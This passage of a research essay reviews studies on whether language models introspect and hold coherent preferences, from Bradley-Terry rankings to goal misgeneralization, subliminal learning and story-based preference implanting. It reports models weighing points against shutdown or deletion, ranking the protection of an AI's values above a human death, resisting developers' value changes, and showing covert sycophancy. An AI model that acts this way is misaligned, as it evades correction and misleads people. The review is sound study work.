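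Lindsey produced a similar effect in Claude. He asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, its reply usually called the word an accident. When he repeated the test and injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the answer, the model more often replied that it had meant the word, and gave a made-up reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the answer, had no comparable effect.

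The model's claim about what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier activations, as privileged access requires. The model also used those activations to disown a word it hadn't chosen, which is one of the signs that would favour a second-order representation. But a simple check of the word against an earlier prediction might be enough to do this, and Lindsey suggests such a mechanism. The reason the model gave for thinking of bread was false, since the thought came from the injection.

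One answer can thus contain both a report that depends on an internal state and an explanation that the model made up. Similarly, the shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why. A made-up explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model can't introspect, and there is no reason to trust an explanation just because it comes with an accurate report of a concept.

It is also unclear how much human self-knowledge would meet the stricter condition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds largely by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If he is right, a model that inferred its own states from indirect signs would be doing roughly what people do. Singh and colleagues allow for this, because they criticize only the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations.

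## Whether a model's choices amount to stable preferences

A model can make up reasons for what it did, as the shoppers did with the stockings, so its account of what it likes is weak evidence that it likes anything. Most researchers who study preferences therefore have a model choose between many different pairs of options and look for a pattern in its choices.

Suppose an assistant can either write a metaphor about regret or convert ten temperatures to Celsius, and it picks the metaphor. It may prefer metaphors, pick whichever option comes first, or have no settled tendency. A preference in the strong sense has to stay the same when the options are reworded, avoid cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and allow sensible trade-offs. It should also stay the same when the options are reordered, and have some effect on the model's behavior outside the test, such as how hard it works.

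A model that chooses at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, on average. Three options make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles. A model that always picks the option shown first also has no preferences among the options, but this is harder to recognize. If researchers show every pair equally often in both orders, each option wins half the time and the model looks indifferent. If they show each pair once, in random order, its choices look random and form cycles just as often.

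A model can pass the order test on one question and fail it on another. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its choice stayed the same when they swapped the options. With a deadline that only the $20,000 could meet, it picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 chose the sum that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

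### From choices to scores

To summarize thousands of choices, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, the chance of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

The formula predicts that the model will choose each of two options 50% of the time if their scores are equal, and will choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time if it leads by 1. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the formula predicts that the model will choose A over C 88% of the time. Software searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

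The Elo scale, used in chess ratings, multiplies these scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A lead of 400 points then means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 600 means odds of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance of being chosen.

Scores fitted to a model's choices always form a ranking, because numbers can always be put in order. Software can fit such scores even to coin tosses, so a ranking doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. Researchers have to check whether the scores predict choices that weren't used to calculate them, or count the cycles in the original choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

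### Rankings of imagined outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made such checks on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked the models which of two they preferred. Instead of Bradley-Terry, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve. The average of the curve is the outcome's score, or utility, and the width measures how much the value varies.

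In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. They sampled 20 answers to each pair, ten with the options in each order. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fit, and 50.3% of the random program's. On average, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a pair 90.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the random program, whose figure is above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

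More capable models made more coherent choices. The utilities better predicted the choices of models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76, and cycles fell below 1% of triples in the largest models. More capable models also valued gambles more consistently. For example, their utility for a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing was closer to the midpoint between their utilities for $100 and for nothing.

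Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems of their own. Their results rule out random choice and are hard to explain by a habit of picking the first option. But they measured stated preferences, meaning what a system says it would choose, and no model received what it chose. A model could give orderly answers by predicting what most people would say. A more capable model would presumably make that prediction more consistently, so this explanation also fits the finding that coherence rises with capability.

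### Tasks that the model must then do

Revealed preferences, the choices a system makes when it must carry them out, avoid part of this problem. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers had to name their choice on the first line of the reply and then carry it out.

In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing silly meanings for acronyms. Because a model might pick the short version just to save effort, Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of text. Models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its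 correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't. Chance could produce a correlation at least as strong as the second about one time in ten.

The result is surprising because developers train assistants to do tedious work for people. But boredom is only one possible explanation. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones had right answers, and the models were instructed not to show any working. A model that tends to avoid mistakes might therefore choose to convert 80 temperatures rather than 160. Giving it a calculator would help separate the two explanations, because that would remove most of the risk of error but none of the repetition.

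The models also chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues used 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, they let models write about any topic, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. The leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 points.

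The leisure result links forced choices to free writing, since the models picked topics that they also wrote about when nobody gave them options. But the leisure questions were the only ones in this set that a language model had written, and the models generally preferred well-written questions, so some of the leisure questions' lead may come from their style.

In a larger set of questions, the models avoided questions when the asker would probably not want to hear the honest answer. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, which means the models would pick an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. However, the same models also labelled the questions, and they agreed only moderately on the labels.

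Anthropic has run similar tests on its Claude models and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include results on revealed preferences between tasks that differ in harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These tests cover only one family of models and fewer kinds of task than the study of 20 models, and Anthropic both trained the models and ran the tests.

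### Cycles and the habit of picking by position

Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models. When the models chose between questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. This seems to confirm the earlier finding with choices that the models had to carry out.

However, some of the trend comes from the order in which the options appear. In a third experiment, the models chose between work tasks from different occupations. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first task by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 Elo points. The study's Bradley-Terry scores adjust for position, but the researchers counted cycles in the original choices, and a model that picks by position will produce many cycles.

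Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias. For questions, the correlation weakened only to −0.60, although the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For work tasks it was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for judging how predictable a model will be. But a model that stops picking by position may have begun to apply values it already had, rather than acquired better-ordered ones. Models that reason before answering had much weaker position biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options before committing to one.

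### Giving up points

A ranking shows which option a model prefers, but not how much it would give up to get it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game. The prompt sets earning points as the goal, and the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brings free time. Eight models each played 50 times at every level in each of six scenarios.

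Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the clearest trade-off when the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices, and by that curve the model would take the three points about 82% of the time at severity 3, 50% at 5.15 and 21% at 7. This looks much like weighing the penalty against the points.

Of the 48 pairs of a model and a scenario, Mikaelson and colleagues classed only five as meaningfully coherent, including this one. In the other four, the model's choices switched abruptly at a particular level. They found a weak trade-off in 17 pairs and none in 26. They also told the models that it was the final round, to test whether the models avoided shutdown only to earn more points later. The results didn't fit that explanation well.

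The count of five is probably too low. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they shifted in the same direction at every level, so a single rise in an otherwise falling curve disqualified them. With 50 answers per level, chance can easily move the measured rate by 7 percentage points. In at least eight of the 17 "weak" pairs, how often the model made its main choice changed by more than 80 percentage points between levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, always took the three points at some levels of capability restriction and never at others. Some of these curves may be erratic, but others may contain only a small reversal.

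The 26 pairs without a trade-off are also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored most penalties but stopped taking three points as soon as the threat of deletion rose above zero. A model that keeps taking the points may have no preference about oversight or computing power, or it may be doing what the prompt asked, since the penalties existed only in the text. Choices that stay the same as the penalty rises are evidence that the described penalty didn't influence the model, but they aren't inconsistent.

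### A better version of the same option

Suppose a model prefers a generator to a bicycle, and a better generator to the ordinary one. It should then prefer the better generator to the bicycle. If it picks the bicycle instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test around this idea, using the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. A language model wrote three worse and three better variations of each outcome, making a ladder of seven steps. After checks by people and another language model, 100 ladders remained. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a statement if its win rate never fell from one step to the next better one. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% would pass, but if the fifth were 48% instead of 65%, the ladder would fail.

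Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, at 80.1%, and the average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Coherence didn't rise with capability. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Models usually did better when they had time to reason.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
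| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the researchers compared two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better. The models' choices seem to stop following this order when each step is compared with an unrelated statement.

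But passing isn't always a sign of good values. A model that rejects the generator however good it is will pass, because its win rate is zero at every step and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat from the worst step to the best, so its high score may come partly from how little the improvements affected its choices. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which could have given it an advantage.

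Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest coherence on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. They had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

### The same choice in a different piece of writing

In ordinary use, a model rarely chooses between two outcomes except while writing something for someone. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and with no context. The models could reason briefly in that setting before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events and the powers and future of AI.

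The broad ranking hardly changed across contexts. The correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Still, 60.8% of outcomes shifted significantly in rank between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to shift, one for each pair of contexts, and the average difference was only 2.5 places out of 50.

Exchange rates were much less stable. Suppose saving a life has a utility of 3 and a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, with "no change" set at 0. The life is worth twice as much as the money. If the money's utility falls to 0.75 in another context, the life is worth four times as much, although the order is the same. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest such ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The number of dollars a model would trade for a life therefore depends partly on the prompt.

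Some changes in ranking also involved outcomes that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video-blog script and for none in the other contexts.

To check whether ordinary variation in prompts could explain such shifts, Trhlik and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B chose between countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers. They also point out that the prompt with no context gave results unlike most of the others, so that prompt isn't a neutral measure of what the model "really" prefers. The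 system card for Claude Mythos Preview offers some support for the effect of context. According to Trhlik and colleagues, it reports that the model's preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, though only in a narrow scenario about its welfare.

What these shifts mean depends on whose preference a model expresses when it writes a Reddit post. It may be predicting what the person posting would want to say, as a speechwriter does, while its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a real change of preference. Their results are strong evidence that one can't assume a preference measured in one use will hold in another, but weaker evidence that the model has no underlying preference.

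### Why the results differ

The studies put different things under the word "coherence", and they gave the models different reasons to care.

| Study | Options | What the choice leads to | What counts as coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Varied imagined outcomes | Nothing | Few cycles, predictable choices |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and tasks | The model starts the task | Few cycles |
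| Mikaelson and colleagues | Points with or without a penalty | Points in a game | A steady response to severity |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better and worse versions of an outcome | Nothing | Win rates that never fall |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Outcomes within a piece of writing | A direction for the text | The same ranks and ratios in every context |

Mazeika and Ajayi drew on the same outcomes, asked nearly the same question and attached no consequences, yet one group reports 92% and the other about 60%. The difference in scoring explains much of this gap. A ladder passes only if all six of its upward steps hold. If each step held 92% of the time, independently of the others, a ladder would pass 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The average ladder score is therefore about what we would expect from a model that gets most comparisons in order and an occasional one wrong.

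The options matter for a similar reason. When a model compares a saved life with a coffee mug, the scores are so far apart that a small disturbance won't change its answer. Neighbouring steps on a ladder, or two outcomes about animals, may have nearly equal scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the chance of choosing either near 50%, so slight changes in wording or context can reverse the order. This would explain why the broad ranking stayed stable across Trhlik's changes of context while exchange rates and the order within some subjects did not. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between rankings of human-life outcomes fell to 0.42 in the worst pair of contexts.

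Whether coherence rises with capability may depend on which models a study includes. Many of the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested were so weak that they struggled to read the question carefully, and the trend for Wang's work tasks largely disappeared without the models that chose options by position. Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly recent models, and six of their 16 configurations were versions of GPT-5.4. So coherence may rise quickly as models learn to compare the options at all and then level off. Greater capability may even make choices less stable across contexts, because a model that can tell a school essay from a Reddit post has more to react to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted most to context and Llama-3.1-8B least.

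Real consequences seem to explain less, since cycles became rarer with capability both when models had to do the chosen task and when nothing followed from the choice. But it isn't clear that doing a task is a consequence for a language model in the way it is for a person. The model produces more text, and nobody has shown that 160 conversions are any worse for it than 80.

Evidence that these preferences affect behaviour outside the choice itself is scarcer, and some of it is negative. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who used models' preferences as incentives to improve their work and found no reliable effect. They also cite a 2025 study by Hua Shen and colleagues, which found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. A person who ranks holidays in Greece above holidays at home will usually save money for the trip, but current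 models can have an orderly ranking without any comparable behaviour. It is not yet known whether models would change their choices if a favourite outcome lost its value, which psychologists test in animals.

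## How preferences form and change in trained systems

How a model's preference formed affects what that preference consists of, and therefore whether the model would give up a favourite outcome that had lost its value. Developers deliberately train models to have some preferences. Others arise unintentionally during training, and a model can also pick up a preference from its context during use.

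### Preferences that developers train for

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would pick one answer over the other. Suppose the model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.6, but a person picks A. The formula gives a 40% probability for that choice, so the loss is about 0.9 nats, and gradient descent raises A's score and lowers B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has judged.

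Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal result under this penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by

exp((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)/β),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. If the answers start out equally likely, A scores higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model writes A 88% of the time.

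The finished assistant doesn't contain the reward model or receive its scores. The assistant's tendencies should match the reward in situations like those in training, but they may not elsewhere.

Some preferences of finished models match what developers aim for. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between questions, allowing a very helpful answer raised a question's score by 204 Elo points, and a high risk of harm lowered it by 120. Other things being equal, the models would pick the more helpful question about 76% of the time and the riskier one about 33%. This is only indirect evidence that training produced the preferences, because the study didn't compare the models with copies that lacked such training. Some models have also acted to keep developers from changing their values, so an existing preference can interfere with later training.

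### The coin at the end of the level

A system can learn the wrong preference even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

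Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward on every training level, but going right seems to be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. It happens only when training is varied enough to teach real skills and another goal coincides with the reward during training but not afterwards.

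It isn't always clear which goal is the wrong one. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on which feature the network learned more easily. An agent may also have more than one substitute goal. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location.

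More varied training helps a lot. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in a level.

Measuring the failure requires a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The study also presents an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward and would turn back for a coin it had passed.

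Unintended preferences are harder to identify in commercial language models, because outsiders don't know exactly what the training rewarded. Wang and colleagues argue that several of the preferences they found, including the aversion to tedious work, have no obvious source in training objectives. The models also tended to avoid real estate tasks, and it's hard to see why anyone would have trained them to do that. But a preference without an obvious source may still have one in the training data, so experiments that change the data are better evidence.

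### Body language in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes such an experiment from September 2026. One language model wrote dialogues in which a helper gave advice, either about a spreadsheet or to someone going through a hard time. Another model turned the dialogues into short stories by adding narration. In some stories, the helper's fingers settled on the keyboard like a pianist's when spreadsheets came up. In others, they stopped mid-keystroke. The helpers gave good advice in both kinds of story and never stated a preference.

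Two more models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either model found a passage naming the preference, such as a mention of unwanted labour. They made three sets of 4,000 stories. In one set, the helpers' body language implied that they liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support. In another it implied the opposite, and in the neutral set it implied neither.

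The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write these stories on request. They trained four copies on each set, then asked each copy in an ordinary chat which of two tasks it would prefer. The questions covered all 400 pairings of 20 spreadsheet tasks with 20 emotional-support tasks, in both orders. The researchers also tested tasks that weren't in the stories, such as solving logic puzzles or picking a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

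| Helpers in the training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Liked spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Disliked spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Neutral stories also changed how often the model chose spreadsheets, so they are the fairest comparison. Compared with them, stories about liking spreadsheets raised that rate by 23 points, and stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered it by 27. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, though mostly in one direction, since the stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered the figure for logic puzzles by only 4 points.

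The effect also appeared with academic subjects. After training on stories in which the helpers' body language suggested that they liked Latin and disliked botany, Kimi chose Latin over botany 81% of the time, up from 36%. The opposite stories lowered this to 22%. The version trained on the pro-Latin stories also chose Ancient Greek over zoology 84% of the time, compared with 28% for the version trained on the opposite stories. In GPT-4.1, the stories about liking spreadsheets raised the choice of spreadsheets from 24% to 67%. The stories about disliking them lowered it to 19%, but neutral stories also lowered it substantially, so the body language may not explain that drop.

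These are stated preferences, because the model answered with a single letter and never did the task. A simple association might also produce them. If pleasant words surround spreadsheets in thousands of stories, a model may favour spreadsheets when asked to choose, even if it has not represented anyone as liking them. Each set also combined a liking with a dislike, so the results can't show which mattered more.

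Other experiments in *Story Imprinting* suggest that it matters which character has the trait, so association isn't the whole explanation. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the two subjects, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

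The stories were artificial and repeated the same trait many times. In a related experiment, traits transferred much less strongly when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data. Still, the result suggests a possible origin for preferences that no developer wanted. If helpful people in novels and forum posts complain about data entry, an assistant could acquire some of its aversion to tedious work from them.

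### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a preference can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They prompted a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. Software removed any reply that contained anything else, and the researchers trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the training.

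A toy network shows how this could happen. Suppose one weight, *w*, affects both which digits a model writes and how much it favours cats, while another, *v*, affects only the digits. Teacher and student both start with *w* = 1, and the prompt about cats affects the teacher as if *w* had risen to 1.5. Training the student to write the teacher's digits may raise its *w* to 1.5, which also makes it favour cats. If training changes *v* instead, the student learns the digits without the preference for cats. In a student with different starting weights, the digits may have no connection to cats. This fits the observation in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although some transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover many subjects.

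The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which determines how many trainable numbers it has. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an add-on of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in the matrix itself. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Each was weaker at higher and lower ranks, and both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

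The preference was hardly stable, because it also depended on wording unrelated to animals. When both training and testing used Qwen's standard system prompt, which gives the model's name, the student with the best add-on mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. With the same add-on but no system prompt in the test, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. In tests with cats and eagles, switching the add-on off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

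Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, but this may not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports far more reliable transfer when researchers alter the teacher's activations instead of its prompt. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer in models that also process images, and it grew stronger with more training data. These results are good evidence that training can pass on an unintended preference, but they don't establish how often this happens in commercial training.

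### A habit or a goal

None of these experiments tests whether a model chooses something because of what the choice leads to. Psychologists test this in animals by making the outcome worthless. In the early 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, they then made the rats ill after eating that food, until the rats refused it. Finally, they gave the rats access to the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

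Withholding the food is essential, because a rat that got a nasty pellet for pressing could learn from that to stop. Without pellets, it has to combine its knowledge that pressing brings the food with its knowledge that the food is now bad. If it presses much less than rats that still like the food, its pressing was directed at a goal, but if it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit. Rats with moderate training usually press less, while rats with very long training often keep pressing. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an action is directed at a goal only if it depends on both the animal's belief that the action causes the outcome and its desire for that outcome.

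Two different computations produce these results. Suppose pressing the lever brings food half the time and the food is worth 2. One system stores the value of pressing as a single number, 1. The other stores the probability of food and the food's worth separately and multiplies them when it chooses, which also gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The illness then reduces the food's worth to 0. The recomputed value becomes 0.5 × 0 = 0, but the stored value is still 1 because the system hasn't pressed the lever since. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would reduce the stored value only as presses went unrewarded. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would fall to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two.

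By Dickinson's test, the frozen CoinRun agent has a habit. Its only input is the picture on the screen, so it would play the same way if the designers made the coin worthless after training. Langosco and colleagues use a weaker definition, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if pursuing some reward explains it better than an unoptimized mechanism does. The agent's skilful run to the end of the level may meet this weaker definition.

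An agent can also have priorities that change with its situation and still not pass. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that has to balance energy, achievement and safety in a simulated world. One network chooses actions for any given set of priorities. A second network sets the priorities according to the agent's current state, and is trained only on a reward for an overall goal such as survival. Suppose fetching a battery is worth 0.8 for energy and 0.1 for achievement, while picking fruit is worth 0.1 and 0.9. If the second network gives energy a weight of 0.8 and achievement 0.2, fetching the battery scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.26. With the weights reversed, picking fruit scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.24.

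The agent did better on the survival task than the fixed-priority versions the researchers tested. Its designers chose the overall goal and the list of objectives, but not when each should come first. The agent's priorities change with its state, much as a rat values food more when it is hungry. But they changed in ways that had worked well during training, so a stored rule linking states to priorities can explain the changes. For a devaluation test, researchers would have to make batteries harmful after training, let the agent discover this outside its usual task, and see whether it still fetched them.

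Researchers could run the test in a language model's context. After many rounds of the Apple and Orange game that Demircan and colleagues gave Llama, the researchers could tell the model that Orange no longer earns a reward and see what it chooses next. A model that recomputes values would avoid Orange at once. But a model might also avoid Orange because it treats the message as an instruction, so the researchers would need to mention the change without suggesting a response. Testing Kimi's preference for spreadsheets would be harder, because it isn't clear what outcome, if any, Kimi chooses spreadsheets for.

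### After a "free" choice

People sometimes form preferences by making choices. Someone who agrees to write an essay against her own opinion often moves towards the view she defended, especially if she believes she chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o does something similar. The model wrote 600 essays for or against Vladimir Putin and 300 on an unrelated subject, each in a separate conversation. After each essay, it rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

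In half of the conversations, GPT-4o received an order to write either a positive or a negative essay. In the rest, it was told that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. After an order, the average ratings that followed positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations of all the ratings. After a "free" choice, they differed by 2.32. The study itself divides the gap by the spread within the two groups, which gives 3.2 and 4.2, far larger than the figures in human experiments.

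About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from the essay being in the context, since positive text tends to lead to more positive text. They argue that this doesn't explain the additional effect of choice, which they call an analogue of human selfhood. They also checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice. Another language model rated the essays' quality and how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result.

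Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context isn't a rival explanation, because every prompt affects a language model through the context. Details that seem irrelevant to people can drastically change a model's answers, so the words about choice can have an effect without anything like a self. Cummins and colleagues also found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o had written it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reply to Cummins et al* that the original study claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

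The finding about authorship could explain most of the shift, but not why offering a choice increased it. That increase seems real, though it may only show that GPT-4o learned from human text how people talk after choosing something. The choice was in name only, because the prompt indicated which essay the researchers wanted. The experiment therefore shows that wording about choice affects GPT-4o's later ratings, but not that GPT-4o formed a preference by making its own choice.

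Models sometimes treat their own earlier choices differently from others'. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when it saw the earlier answer and 31.3% when it didn't.

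A model's apparent preference for itself may depend more on the label in the prompt than on what the model actually did or is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o tended to match positive words with its own name. When the prompt falsely identified it as Gemini, it favoured Gemini instead. In three of four repeat experiments, it assigned every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT.

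A preference that depends on the context in this way lasts only as long as the context, unless a memory file brings it back. It could last longer if developers later trained a model on such conversations. An opinion of Putin that began with one prompt could then enter the weights without anyone intending it, as the helpers' feelings about spreadsheets did.

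## Which capacities would be evidence of intelligence

If a model can pick up a preference that nobody meant to give it, it does more than its makers ordered, which is relevant to one of the oldest objections to intelligent machines. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him. He had a small program on the Manchester computer that returned a sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. But he expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine.

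Turing's better reply to the objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do was that a machine could learn. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher could use rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done, but these carry so little information that the machine would also need instructions in some language. By the end, the teacher would know little about what went on inside the machine, so it would be odd to say that it did only what the teacher knew how to order.

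Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they completely describe how it will react. He answered that only the less fundamental rules change, and drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it. The controller with the extra thermometer works this way too.

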